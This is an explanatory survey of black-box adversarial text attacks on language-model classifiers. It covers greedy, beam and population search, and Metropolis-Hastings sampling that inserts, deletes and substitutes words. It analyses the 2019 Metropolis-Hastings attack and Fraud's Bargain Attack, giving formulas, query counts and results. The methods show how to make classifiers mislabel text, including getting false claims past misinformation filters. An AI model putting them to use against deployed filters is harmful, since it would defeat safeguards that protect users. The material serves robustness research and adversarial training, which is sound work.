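# Markov-chain and other search methods for black-box adversarial text that insert, delete and substitute words or characters

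## How an attack searches for a misclassified text

An adversarial text is one that has been edited slightly so that a language model misclassifies it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. For example, changing one word might make a sentiment classifier label a favourable film review as hostile, or a misplaced space might get a false claim past a misinformation filter. Researchers construct such texts to find out how much a classifier depends on wording that shouldn't matter, and to collect examples for further training. The idea came from image recognition, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Words can't be changed this gradually, since nothing lies halfway between "film" and "movie", so an attack on text has to pick from a list of discrete edits, try some of them, and see how the classifier's output changes.

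Most black-box text attacks only replace words, usually with near-synonyms, so the word count stays the same. A smaller group also inserts and deletes words or characters. Some of these choose edits with a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. Their designers claim that a wider set of edits reaches misclassified texts that word swaps miss, and that a random search escapes dead ends where the usual step-by-step search stops. Both claims are hard to interpret without defining which texts an attack searches through and the rule by which it moves from one to the next.

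### What the attacker can see

The classifier under attack is called the *victim model*. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two levels of access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the whole model, including its parameters and gradients (the derivatives that show which small internal change would shift the output most). In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only the model's output.

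There are two levels of black-box access. A *score-based* attack receives the probability that the victim assigns to each class, while a *label-only* attack receives only the winning class. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, use the equally common names soft-label and hard-label, and note that most commercial interfaces give no scores. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, call score-based access "grey-box".

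If an edit lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.97 to 0.81, a score-based attacker knows that the edit helped, but a label-only attacker sees only that the label has not changed. Label-only attacks therefore tend to start by making random substitutions until the label changes, then work back towards the original text while keeping the label wrong.

Each call to the victim is a *query*, and researchers usually compare attacks by the number of queries they make. Queries cost money, and a long run of nearly identical inputs may give the attacker away, as Guo and colleagues note. The total depends on the counting rule. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark that ran text-editing attacks against a current decision model called Jev, counts each distinct request within a search as one query, even if the request is cached or bundles several questions.

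### Three edits and their limits

A sentiment classifier should label the sentence "The film was never dull" positive. An attack can substitute, insert or delete whole words or single characters in it.

| Edit | On words | On characters |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The movie was never dull | The fi1m was never dull |
| Insertion | The film was honestly never dull | The film was ne ver dull |
| Deletion | Film was never dull | The film was nver dull |

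The *edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, illustrate it with "Hello", which is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" and at distance 2 from "Haloo". The distance depends on the unit being edited, so replacing "film" with "movie" is one edit if the unit is the word and five if it is the character.

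The *modification rate* is the number of word edits divided by the number of words. Papers on word-swap attacks often compute it more simply, by comparing the two texts position by position and counting mismatches. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) defines it this way. This works when both texts have the same number of words. But adding "honestly" to the front of the example sentence is a single edit that moves every later word one place to the right, so comparing by position gives a mismatch everywhere. The modification rate for an attack that inserts and deletes words therefore needs to use the edit distance.

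Without further rules the task would be trivial. Deleting "never" yields "The film was dull", which a classifier will call negative, and rightly so. Attacks therefore impose *constraints*, conditions that an edited text must pass before it counts: a maximum modification rate, a minimum similarity to the original according to some automatic measure, a substitute with the same part of speech. For the label-only case Chen and colleagues write the whole problem in one line. Given a text X with correct label y, find X′ such that

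f(X′) ≠ y, Pert(X, X′) ≤ ρ, Sim(X, X′) ≥ τ, Q ≤ B,

where f is the victim model, Pert the modification rate, Sim the similarity, Q the number of queries spent, and ρ, τ and B are limits that the experimenter sets. They attack only texts that the victim classifies correctly to begin with, and *attack success rate* is the share of those texts for which the attack finds an X′ meeting every condition.

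The *search space* is the set of edited texts that the permitted edits can produce and the constraints allow. It is larger when an attack permits more kinds of edit or has looser constraints. A high success rate may therefore reflect an effective search, a rich set of edits or a lenient definition of success. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) complain in *Searching for a Search Method* that many papers change the search and the search space at the same time, then attribute the success to the search.

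### Too many texts to try

The obvious method is to query the victim on every text in the search space and keep the best. Yoo and colleagues show why nobody does. Suppose a text has W words and each word has T possible substitutes. Every position then has T + 1 options, the original word among them, and the choices multiply. Leaving out the unedited text, the number of candidates is

(T + 1)^W − 1.

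A 20-word sentence with 10 possible substitutes for each word has 11^20 − 1, or about 6.7 × 10^20, altered versions. Testing them all at a thousand queries a second would take some 21 billion years. Constraints rule out many of these texts, but an attacker still has to find the ones that remain.

Deletion adds one more option at each position. With T + 2 options, the same 20-word sentence has about 3.8 × 10^21 combinations. Insertion removes the fixed length that the formula assumes. A 20-word sentence has 21 gaps, counting the two ends, and each inserted word creates another gap, so the search space is infinite unless a constraint caps the number of edits. Even if an attack can insert at most one word per gap, chosen from ten candidates, insertion multiplies the count by 11^21, giving roughly 2.8 × 10^43 combinations of edits, some of which produce the same text.

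Character edits behave in the same way. "The film was never dull" has 23 characters, including spaces, and 24 gaps around them. For an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, Abad Rocamora and colleagues' bound allows up to 1,316 texts within one edit and 1.9 million within two. The bound grows exponentially with the number of edits, and they too conclude that trying every text is infeasible.

### Greedy, beam and population search

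Since exhaustive search fails, an attack needs a rule for choosing which texts to query. TextAttack, a toolkit of ready-made attacks, has a separate component for this rule, called the search method, alongside the goal, the permitted edits and the constraints. Of the sixteen attacks on classifiers listed in its documentation, eleven search greedily, three use a genetic algorithm, one uses particle swarm optimisation, one uses beam search, and none uses a Markov chain.

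All these methods need a score to guide the search. In the score-based setting, this is usually one minus the probability that the victim model assigns to the correct label, so a higher score means the text is closer to misclassification.

*Greedy search* queries the victim on every text that is one edit away from the current one, moves to the text with the highest score, and repeats until the label flips or no edit raises the score. Much of the querying comes from re-examining every word in every round, which most greedy attacks avoid by *word importance ranking*. They first remove or mask each word in turn and record how far the victim's score moves. Fazla and colleagues define the importance of word i as the victim's output for the correct label on the full sentence minus its output for that label with word i masked. The attack then goes through the words once, from most to least important,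 and keeps the substitute for each that raises the score most. This is faster, but an attack that settles one word before moving to the next does not revisit it, and Guo and colleagues observe that the combinations of positions still available to it shrink with every step.

*Beam search* keeps several texts at once. In each round it edits all of them in every permitted way, ranks the new texts by score, and keeps the best b, where b is the beam width. Fazla and colleagues search a tree whose root is the original text. At each level, their attack can replace, delete or keep one more word. For each text in the beam, a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, suggests the replacements.

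*Population search* keeps a set of edited texts and improves them together. A genetic algorithm maintains a few dozen texts, changes a random word in each, and then crosses them, so that a new text takes some of its words from one parent and some from another. More successful texts are more likely to be chosen as parents. Particle swarm optimisation crosses each text with the best version of that text found so far and with the best text found so far in the whole population.

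The number of queries differs widely between search methods. Yoo and colleagues express it in terms of W and T. For the sentence of 20 words with 10 substitutes each, changing no word more than once, their formulas give roughly the following numbers.

| Search method | Growth in queries | At most, for W = 20 and T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word importance ranking | W × T | 220 |
| Greedy | W² × T | 2,100 |
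| Beam, width 8 | b × W² × T | 15,400 |
| Genetic, 60 texts, 20 rounds | rounds × texts × T | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm, 60 texts, 20 rounds | rounds × texts × W × T | 240,000 |

These are upper limits, since an attack stops as soon as it succeeds. All of them are far smaller than 6.7 × 10^20, so every method examines only a tiny fraction of the search space and depends on searching the right part of it.

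### Local optima

A small example shows how a greedy search can look in the wrong part. Suppose an attacker has three possible edits to a text: A replaces a word, B inserts one and C deletes one. Each edit is either on or off, which makes eight texts. The victim chooses between two labels and gives the wrong one these probabilities:

| Edits on | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
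| Wrong-label score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The attack succeeds if the score exceeds 0.50, and only BC scores that high. Greedy search starts from the original text at 0.10, tries each edit, and keeps A, which raises the score to 0.30. From A it can switch on B (0.25), switch on C (0.20) or switch A off again (0.10). All three score below 0.30, so the search stops and the attack fails. B and C each lower the score alone and raise it only together, so a search that judges one edit at a time misses the combination.

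The text with only A switched on is a *local optimum* because no single permitted edit improves it, although a better text exists further away. In *A Tutorial on Variable Neighborhood Search*, Hansen and Mladenović (2003) define a local optimum relative to a neighbourhood, the set of solutions one allowed move away, and note that an optimum for one kind of move need not be an optimum for another. If the attacker could also make a fourth edit D, such as inserting a different word, and A and D together scored 0.60, the text with only A would no longer be a local optimum. This is the best theoretical reason for expecting insertion and deletion to help a greedy attack, and it doesn't depend on any randomness in the search.

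More moves do not remove every local optimum, however. If the search can switch either one or two edits at a time, it can reach six texts from A, but all six score below 0.30, so A remains a local optimum. Greedy search still succeeds because BC is two switches from the original text, so the search moves there in its first step and never visits A. A wider set of edits can therefore help a search either leave a local optimum or avoid it.

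Beam search can reach BC with single switches. With a width of 2, it tries A, B and C in the first round and keeps the two best, A and B. In the second round it produces AB and AC from A, and AB and BC from B. BC scores 0.80. B survived the first round, although it scores less than the unedited text, because the beam search that Yoo and colleagues describe ranks only the new texts against one another. By the end of the second round, the search has queried the victim on seven of the eight texts.

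Yoo and colleagues run greedy search as a beam search of width 1, so it moves to the best new text even when that text is worse than the current one. But their searches may change each word only once, and if an edit can't be undone, the path runs from A to AB to ABC and ends at 0.28 without reaching BC. To reach BC from A, a search has to accept a lower score temporarily and undo an edit that looked good when it was made.

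### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

Most of the Markov-chain attacks build on the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory published its first form in 1953, and W. K. Hastings generalised it in 1970. The algorithm was designed to draw samples from a probability distribution that is too complex to sample directly. It takes a random walk through the possibilities, and the share of time it spends at each one matches its probability. *The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm* (Robert, 2015) compares the method to visiting a museum during a blackout with only a small torch. The visitor can't see a whole painting at once but can move the beam across it until they have seen every part.

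The algorithm needs two ingredients. The *target distribution* π gives every text a weight, and the walk should visit texts in proportion to these weights. The *proposal distribution* g(x′|x) is the probability that the walk, standing at text x, suggests x′ as its next text. One step then goes as follows. The walk draws a suggestion x′ from g and computes the *acceptance probability*

α = min{1, π(x′) g(x|x′) / [π(x) g(x′|x)]}.

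With probability α it moves to x′. Otherwise it stays at x, and x counts as visited once more.

The first factor, π(x′)/π(x), compares the weights of the two texts. It is the only factor that matters when suggestions are equally likely in both directions. In that case, the walk always accepts a move "uphill" and accepts a move "downhill" with some probability above zero (Chib and Greenberg, 1995, *Understanding the Metropolis-Hastings Algorithm*). For example, it accepts a text with half the weight of the current one half the time, whereas greedy search never accepts a downhill move.

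Because π enters only as a ratio, any constant multiplier cancels. The attacker therefore doesn't need to turn weights into probabilities, which would mean adding them up over all 6.7 × 10^20 texts in the search space, and can instead write down a formula that is large for the texts the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues multiply the sentence's probability under a language model, which favors fluent sentences, by the victim's probability for a wrong label. In the label-only setting the second probability is not available, so Guo and colleagues replace it with a record of which word positions have flipped the label so far. They then use the same formula for α.

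The second factor, g(x|x′)/g(x′|x), corrects for lopsided suggestions. Chib and Greenberg derive it from a balance condition: in the long run, the traffic from x to x′ should equal the traffic from x′ to x, or

π(x) g(x′|x) α(x′|x) = π(x′) g(x|x′) α(x|x′).

Suppose the walk would go from x to x′ too often without rejections. It then accepts every move from x′ to x, which sets α(x|x′) to 1, and rejects just enough moves from x to x′ to make the two sides equal. Solving for α(x′|x) gives the fraction in the rule. If the walk would instead go from x′ to x too often, the fraction exceeds 1, and the "min" caps it at 1 because α is a probability.

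This correction cancels when a walk swaps words evenly within fixed lists, but not when it inserts and deletes words. For example, suppose a walk at a 20-word text is equally likely to try an insertion or a deletion. To insert a particular word in a particular place, it must choose insertion (1/2), the right gap (1/21) and the right word from, say, ten candidates (1/10). To undo that from the resulting 21-word text, it must choose deletion (1/2) and the right word to remove (1/21). The deletion is ten times as likely to be proposed as the insertion, so the rule multiplies the weight ratio by ten for an insertion and by one tenth for a deletion. Without the correction, an attack would visit each longer text only a tenth as often as it should, given its weight relative to that of the text one word shorter.

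Because of the same factor, a Metropolis-Hastings attack must be able to reverse any change it can make. If its walk can delete words but never put them back, g(x|x′) is zero for every deletion, so α is zero and the walk rejects every deletion it proposes. The walk must also be able to get from any text with positive weight to any other, in however many steps, a property that Robert calls irreducibility.

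In the earlier example with edits A, B and C, suppose the weight of each text is its wrong-label score, and the walk picks one of the three edits at random and suggests switching it on or off. Every switch is as likely as its reversal, so the second factor is 1. At A, where greedy search stopped, the walk may suggest AB and accept it with probability 0.25/0.30, or 83%. From AB it may suggest ABC, which it always accepts because 0.28 is more than 0.25. From ABC it may suggest switching off A, the edit that looked best at the start, and it always accepts that too, which leads to BC. Only the step from A to AB lowers the score, and only slightly.

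The walk has about a 3% chance of taking exactly these three steps in succession, and about a 9% chance of making the three switches in succession in any of the six possible orders. On average it needs 14 or 15 suggestions to get from A to BC. Trying every text would take only eight queries, so the walk is inefficient for a space this small. Once it reaches BC, it rejects most suggestions to leave. The eight scores add up to 2.06, so in the long run the walk spends 0.80/2.06, or 39%, of its time at BC, compared with 15% at A. An attack can stop at its first visit to BC, but the attacker can't tell from the rule or the long-run share how many queries it will take to get there.

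## The Metropolis-Hastings attack of 2019

Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack from *CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a program for writing sentences that meet set conditions, such as a slogan that must contain both "BMW" and "sports". Language models of the time wrote from left to right, so it was hard to ensure that a required word would appear later and fit. CGMH starts from a finished but poor text, which can be just the keywords in a row, and uses a Markov chain to improve it one word at a time. Three of its five authors then wrote the attack with Huangzhao Zhang, and they presented it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2019.

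### The sentence generator behind it

An older technique, Gibbs sampling, redraws one word after another according to how well each candidate fits its neighbours. It can't change the number of words, so it can't grow a sentence out of two keywords. Miao and colleagues therefore added insertion and deletion. At each step their chain picks a word at random and then, with probability 1/3 each, replaces it, inserts a word there or deletes it. The target distribution is

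π(x) ∝ LM(x) · M(x),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", LM(x) is the probability that a language model gives the sentence x, and M(x) measures how well x meets the condition. For keywords, M is 1 if they all appear and 0 otherwise. For paraphrasing, M compares the new sentence with the original, for instance by the similarity of their word vectors, so the chain favours sentences that are fluent and still close in meaning.

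One of their runs began with "what movie do you like most". The chain changed "what" to "which", deleted "most", inserted "best", changed "like" to "think", and inserted "the" and "is", ending at "which movie do you think is the best". The sentence one step earlier, "which movie do you think the best", was worse English than the original.

To replace a word, the chain draws the new one in proportion to the target weight of the resulting sentence:

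g(x′|x) = π(x′) / Σ_w π(x with w in that position).

A replacement leaves the other words unchanged, so the sum is the same for the move from x to x′ and for the move back. The sum and the two weights cancel in the acceptance probability, which leaves α = 1. The chain accepts every replacement because the proposal already weights candidates by the target distribution.

An insertion first puts a placeholder into the text and then fills it in the same way. A deletion just removes the word. When insertion and deletion are equally likely, the acceptance probability for an insertion simplifies to

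α = min{1, Σ_w π(x with w inserted) / π(x)}.

In this formula, the probability of accepting an insertion depends on the combined weight of all the sentences with one more word at that point, divided by the weight of the current sentence, and not on which word the chain drew. If this ratio is one tenth, the chain accepts one insertion in ten. For a deletion, the ratio is inverted. In the paraphrasing experiments, the chain accepted 8 to 11% of insertions and 3 to 5% of deletions, depending on the choice of M.

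Insertion and deletion also let the walk get from any text to any other, as required. In the worst case, it deletes every word of one sentence and then inserts every word of the other. In practice it doesn't need to go that far. Miao and colleagues needed about 150 steps to turn a row of keywords into a fluent sentence, and fewer than 50 to change over a fifth of the words in a paraphrase. The general approach is still in use. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a Metropolis-Hastings chain for sampling language-model output that obeys a formal grammar.

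### From paraphrase to attack

The black-box attack keeps most of this machinery and changes the target. Zhang and colleagues define it as

π(x) ∝ LM(x) · C(ỹ|x),

where C(ỹ|x) is the victim's probability for a wrong label ỹ. An edit that makes the sentence half as probable but raises the wrong label from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore doubles the weight. The victim's probability takes the place that M had in CGMH, and with M goes the only part of the paraphrasing target that refers to the original text. The attack starts from the original and stops as soon as the label changes, and nothing else in the formula keeps the result close to it.

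The attack moves through the text word by word, whereas CGMH picks positions at random. After the last word, it returns to the first. At each word, the attack proposes a replacement, insertion or deletion, chosen with preset probabilities.

A replacement needs candidates, and here queries become expensive. The attack draws the new word in proportion to π, as CGMH does, so it has to know C for every candidate sentence, and each of these costs a query. With the whole vocabulary as candidates (Miao and colleagues used dictionaries of 30,000 to 50,000 words) a single proposal would take tens of thousands of queries. Zhang and colleagues therefore select 30 candidates beforehand with two language models that never consult the victim. A forward model gives the probability of a word given everything before it, and a backward model gives its probability given everything after it. The score is the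 product

S(w) = LM(w | words before) · LM_b(w | words after),

and the 30 highest-scoring words go on to the victim. Insertion works the same way, after a random word has opened a place in the text. The attack may make at most 200 proposals. At 30 queries each, that comes to 6,000, which is also the limit on queries in the experiments.

The victim model's scores influence which of the 30 words the attack draws, so its proposals already favour misclassification before the accept-or-reject step.

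### Why the white-box version only replaces

Zhang and colleagues also built a white-box version, which differs only in how it selects the 30 candidates. It multiplies S(w) by a measure of how closely the change in word vector, from the old word to the new one, aligns with the gradient of the victim model's loss. This ranks candidates higher if they push the victim towards the wrong label, so the attack makes fewer queries with words that have no effect.

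This version does not insert or delete words. Before an insertion, there is no word vector at that position, so there is no gradient to compute. Inserting a random word first would give the gradient for the sentence with that word in it, not for the sentence the attack is editing, and the change between the two sentences is discrete, so it has no derivative.

### Results against a genetic word-swap attack

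Zhang and colleagues compared their method with the genetic algorithm from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which only substitutes words. They ran the attacks on two tasks. The IMDB task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither.

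The victim model on IMDB was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, and its accuracy was 83.1%. On SNLI it was BiDAF, which matches the words of the two sentences against each other, and its accuracy was 81.1%. The attacks were tested on 1,000 reviews and 500 sentence pairs, drawn at random from those that the victim classified correctly. On IMDB the Metropolis-Hastings attacks were not allowed to change negations or words that a sentiment dictionary marks as emotional, such as "great".

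| Task | Attack | Success (%) | Queries | Perplexity | Proposals accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Genetic word swap | 98.7 | 1,427.5 | 421.1 | – |
| IMDB | Black-box Metropolis-Hastings | 98.7 | 1,372.1 | 385.6 | 17.9 |
| IMDB | White-box Metropolis-Hastings | 99.9 | 748.2 | 375.3 | 34.4 |
| SNLI | Genetic word swap | 76.8 | 971.9 | 834.1 | – |
| SNLI | Black-box Metropolis-Hastings | 86.6 | 681.7 | 358.8 | 9.7 |
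| SNLI | White-box Metropolis-Hastings | 88.6 | 525.0 | 332.4 | 13.3 |

On the film reviews, the black-box attack barely improved on the baseline, with the same success rate and 4% fewer queries. Every attack succeeded on nearly all the reviews, which left little room for success rates to differ. On SNLI, it used 30% fewer queries and succeeded on 433 of the 500 pairs, compared with 384 for the baseline. The difference in successes is too large to attribute to sampling chance.

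The table also shows how short the walks were. At about 30 queries per proposal, the average attack on SNLI made about 23 proposals and accepted two. On IMDB it made about 46 and accepted eight. Alzantot and colleagues put the average IMDB review at 229 words, so a typical attack ended well before the sweep had passed once through a review of that length. A chain needs far more steps before its visits follow the target distribution, so the algorithm's long-run guarantee does not cover attacks this short.

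The white-box attack makes only replacements and accepts 13 to 34% of them, which is odd because CGMH accepts all replacements. One likely reason is that the attack chooses its 30 candidates partly by the gradient at the current word, so the list changes when the word changes. If the old word isn't on the new list, the change can't be reversed and the attack has to reject it.

*Perplexity* measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, and researchers treat a lower value as a sign of fluency. Zhang and colleagues measured it with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The genetic attack's SNLI sentences had more than twice the perplexity of those from the black-box Metropolis-Hastings attack. Some of this gap follows from the design, since the Metropolis-Hastings target rewards probability under a language model, which is much the same thing that GPT-2 perplexity measures. The genetic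 attack also uses a language model, but only to discard the candidates that fit worst.

Grammar also accounts for some of the difference. For the hypothesis "empty trash cans are sitting on a beach", the genetic attack changed "empty" to "empties", which is close in word-vector space but ungrammatical here. The black-box attack produced "the trash cans" instead, though it also changed "on a beach" to "in a beach".

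### What the volunteers judged

Three volunteers labelled 40 IMDB reviews on which all the attacks had succeeded. A review counted as truly adversarial if the victim model misclassified it and the volunteer still gave it the original label. This was true of 118 of 120 judgements (98.3%) for the genetic attack, 119 (99.2%) for the black-box attack and 116 (96.7%) for the white-box attack. The labels therefore almost always survived, but the differences are too small to show which attack preserves them best. The ban on emotional words and negations probably helped, because it protected the words that express a reviewer's verdict.

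The volunteers also ranked 20 SNLI examples by fluency, from 1 for the most fluent version to 3 for the least. The black-box attack averaged 1.80, the genetic attack 1.93 and the white-box attack 2.03. Gaps of this size could easily arise by chance in 60 rankings even if the three were equally fluent. The white-box attack had the lowest GPT-2 perplexity but the worst average rank, so perplexity did not match the human rankings on this small sample. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradient leads the attack to choose words that read badly to people.

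The volunteers did not relabel the SNLI examples, although the black-box attack had its clear lead on SNLI and no ban on particular words applied there. An attack on SNLI counts as a success when the victim model's prediction changes, but if the edit also changed the correct label, the new prediction may be correct. Alzantot and colleagues had tested label preservation on a larger scale, though also only for film reviews. Their 20 volunteers judged 100 adversarial texts, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label.

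### Training on the adversarial examples

In adversarial training, a researcher adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data and retrains the classifier from scratch. Zhang and colleagues expected fluent examples to work better. Because awkward sentences lie outside the range of normal English, a classifier can learn to handle them without changing how it treats ordinary text. To learn from fluent examples, it has to move its decision boundary in the region where real texts lie.

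They trained a new IMDB classifier on the examples from each attack and then attacked the new classifiers. The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so a lower number means a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | Genetic attack | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original victim | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| After genetic examples | 93.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| After black-box examples | 93.0 | 95.7 | 99.7 |
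| After white-box examples | 92.4 | 97.5 | 100.0 |

Training on the Metropolis-Hastings examples gave some protection against the genetic attack, whereas training on the genetic examples gave none against Metropolis-Hastings. But the protection was slight in every case. Even in the best result in the table, the classifier fails on more than nine texts in ten, and no training set noticeably affected the white-box attack. Alzantot and colleagues had no more success when they retrained a classifier on 1,000 of their own examples. It classified almost all of the adversarial texts in its training set correctly but was no more robust to new ones.

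A further experiment asked whether the examples raise ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues added 250 of them to SNLI training sets of three sizes.

| Classifier | 10,000 training texts | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original victim | 58.9% | 65.8% | 73.0% |
| With genetic examples | 58.8% | 66.1% | 73.6% |
| With white-box examples | 60.0% | 66.9% | 73.5% |

Training on the white-box examples improved accuracy by about one point on the two smaller sets and half a point on the largest, where the genetic examples worked just as well. Zhang and colleagues report that these gains are statistically significant. The white-box examples came from the version of the attack that only replaces words, so the gains don't show whether training on inserted and deleted words helps.

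### Unequal constraints

Yoo and colleagues criticise the comparison with the genetic attack. Alzantot and colleagues had imposed rules on that attack to preserve the text's meaning, but Zhang and colleagues claimed a better search without imposing any such rules on their own. The genetic attack's published settings show how much this could matter. For each word, it considers only the eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance, in a vector space adjusted so that neighbours are synonyms. A language model then cuts these to four. The attack may change at most 20% of the words in a review and 25% of those in an SNLI hypothesis.

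An average hypothesis has nine words, so under these settings the genetic attack can change two of them, each to one of four near-synonyms. The Metropolis-Hastings attack can put any of 30 words at every position, whether or not they are related in meaning to the original, and can also insert and delete words. With so many more possible edits, it should succeed more often regardless of the search method.

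"Without any constraints" is slightly too strong, because of the banned words on IMDB. But this exception strengthens the objection. The Metropolis-Hastings attack only matched its rival on IMDB, where it could not change the decisive words, and led by ten points on the task without the ban. This pattern is only suggestive, because the tasks also differ in other ways, especially sentence length.

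Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack has no rule requiring a replacement to have a similar meaning, and that it may swap nouns and verbs for irrelevant ones, as when a man's "mouth" becomes his "car". They call similarity constraints essential for tasks like SNLI and propose capping the distance between word vectors. Miao and colleagues had already put a similarity term into CGMH's target distribution for paraphrasing, so the attack could have included one from the start.

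They also admit that some outputs are unfinished sentences. The attack returns its text as soon as the label flips, even if the chain has just deleted a word and not yet repaired the gap. They suggest requiring the sentence to end properly before the attack can return it.

### Replication, and the test nobody ran

Another reason Yoo and colleagues left the attack out of their benchmark was that they could not replicate its results. They report this in a one-line footnote, without figures or a description of what they tried, so the problem might be in the original results or in settings they had no way to reproduce. The 2019 numbers are therefore supported only by the original experiments.

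Later reruns don't settle the matter. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, used the attack as a baseline with up to 1,000 iterations instead of 200 proposals. They say it draws candidates from a masked language model and uses gradients to guide its sampling, which does not match the black-box attack of 2019. They also object that it has no way to keep the number of edits low, and the target formula supports this objection because it has no penalty for changing more words.

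Even if the 2019 results hold, they can't show that insertion and deletion help, because Zhang and colleagues never ran the black-box attack with replacement alone, or with one of the other moves removed. The closest test is the white-box attack, which matched or beat the black-box attack on both tasks without insertion or deletion. But it also used gradients, and there is no way to tell how much they made up for the missing moves. The comparison with the genetic attack doesn't isolate the effect of insertion and deletion either, because the search, the permitted edits and the constraints all differed.

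A different team, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2022), came closer to separating the search from the edits in *SHARP*. They attacked a dependency parser, a program that works out which word each other word in a sentence depends on. They used the same three moves and included similarity to the original in the target. They argue that without such a term, an attack tends to produce the same output whatever sentence it starts from. They then compared search methods on 300 sentences by the share of words that the attacked parser attached wrongly, judged against a second parser's output. Metropolis-Hastings reached 18.7%, beam search 33.6%, and a hybrid that starts mostly with random sampling and shifts to beam search 36.6%. On a part-of-speech tagger, the figures were 5.8%, 14.8% and 15.1%.

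Random sampling alone did clearly worse here, though the hybrid's small lead suggests that some sampling can help early in a search. The methods probably used different numbers of queries. With the settings in *SHARP*, a step of beam search scores up to ten texts, while a Metropolis-Hastings step needs to score only one new text. The sampler also proposes words according to their probability under a language model, without the victim's scores that guide the 2019 attack. Removing the similarity term from the hybrid's target barely changed its success rate, from 35.8% to 36.2%. This is some evidence that a mild preference for similar meaning reduces an attack's success only slightly, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of strict limits like those on the genetic attack.

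The most recent attack in this line, the label-only method of Guo and colleagues, unlike earlier ones, uses only synonym substitution, without insertion or deletion. Its target is higher for text that is more similar to the original.

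## Fraud's Bargain Attack: random insertion, removal and substitution of words

The 2019 experiments did not show whether insertion and deletion help a Markov-chain attack, because nobody ran the attack without them. *Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) presents another Metropolis-Hastings attack that inserts, deletes and substitutes words. Ni's doctoral thesis, *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024), repeats and extends the main experiments and reports a run with substitution alone.

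The attack is meant to fix a weakness of word importance ranking. Attacks that rank the words and change the top few need the number of changes set in advance, but the best number differs from one text to the next. Fraud's Bargain Attack sets no number and instead picks words at random, favoring the important ones, and keeps or discards each edit by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. *Fraud's Bargain Attacks to Textual Classifiers via Metropolis-Hasting Sampling*, a two-page conference abstract by Ni, Sun and Liu, explains the name by comparing the random edits to malicious "deals" and the acceptance rule to an experienced fraud who appraises them. The journal version, *Fraud's Bargain Attack* (2024), appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*.

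### Earlier attacks with all three edits

At least three earlier attacks combined substitution, insertion and removal of words, although Ni and colleagues write that none could. In one of these, *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) used insertion, modification and removal against character-level and word-level classifiers. Their black-box version found the important parts of a text by hiding one part at a time and querying the victim classifier.

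Three months later, *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) introduced a greedy attack that goes through the words from most to least important and chooses each edit by part of speech. If the word is an adverb with a large effect on the classifier, the attack removes it. If the word is an adjective and the best candidate is an adverb, the attack inserts the adverb in front of it. Otherwise it replaces the word. The candidates include synonyms, typos that happen to be real words ("god" for "good"), and words whose sentiment depends on the genre, such as "hilarious", which is praise for a comedy but not for a horror film. The attack uses gradients, so it is not black-box.

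The third is Zhang and colleagues' 2019 attack, which already combined the three edits in a Metropolis-Hastings chain. The 2023 paper does not cite it, though Ni describes it in the thesis, including its removals and insertions. The conference abstract claims more vaguely that no earlier work used an "optimized combination" of the three edits, but the 2019 attack contradicts most readings of that too. The newer attack differs mainly in how it chooses positions, in rewarding similarity to the original, and in continuing to search after its first success.

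### How the attack proposes an edit

Ni and colleagues call the part that proposes edits the *word manipulation process*. It makes three successive random choices. The first is the type of edit, which is insertion with probability 0.2, substitution with 0.6 or removal with 0.2.

The second choice is the position. The attack scores the words by deletion, as in word importance ranking, but measures the drop in the victim's logit for the correct class, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability. If F is that logit, the drop for word i and the chance of choosing it are

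I_i = F(x) − F(x without word i), p(i) = exp(I_i) / Σ_j exp(I_j).

The second formula is the softmax function. Suppose the drops for the five words of "The film was never dull" are 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 3.0 and 1.0. The attack then picks "never" 75% of the time, "dull" 10% of the time, and one of the other three words 15% of the time. A greedy attack with the same scores would always start with "never". The preference is much weaker in a long text. If one word in a 229-word film review has a drop of 3.0 and all the others have zero, the attack picks that word only 8% of the time.

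Strictly speaking, this step needs slightly more than score-based access, because a victim's class probabilities do not determine its logits.

The third choice is the new word. For a substitution, the attack masks the old word and draws from a mixture of three distributions:

- with weight 0.1, everything that a masked language model predicts for the gap, in proportion to its probability;
- with weight 0.4, the model's k most likely words, all with equal chances;
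- with weight 0.5, the k nearest neighbours of the old word in BERT's embedding space, again with equal chances.

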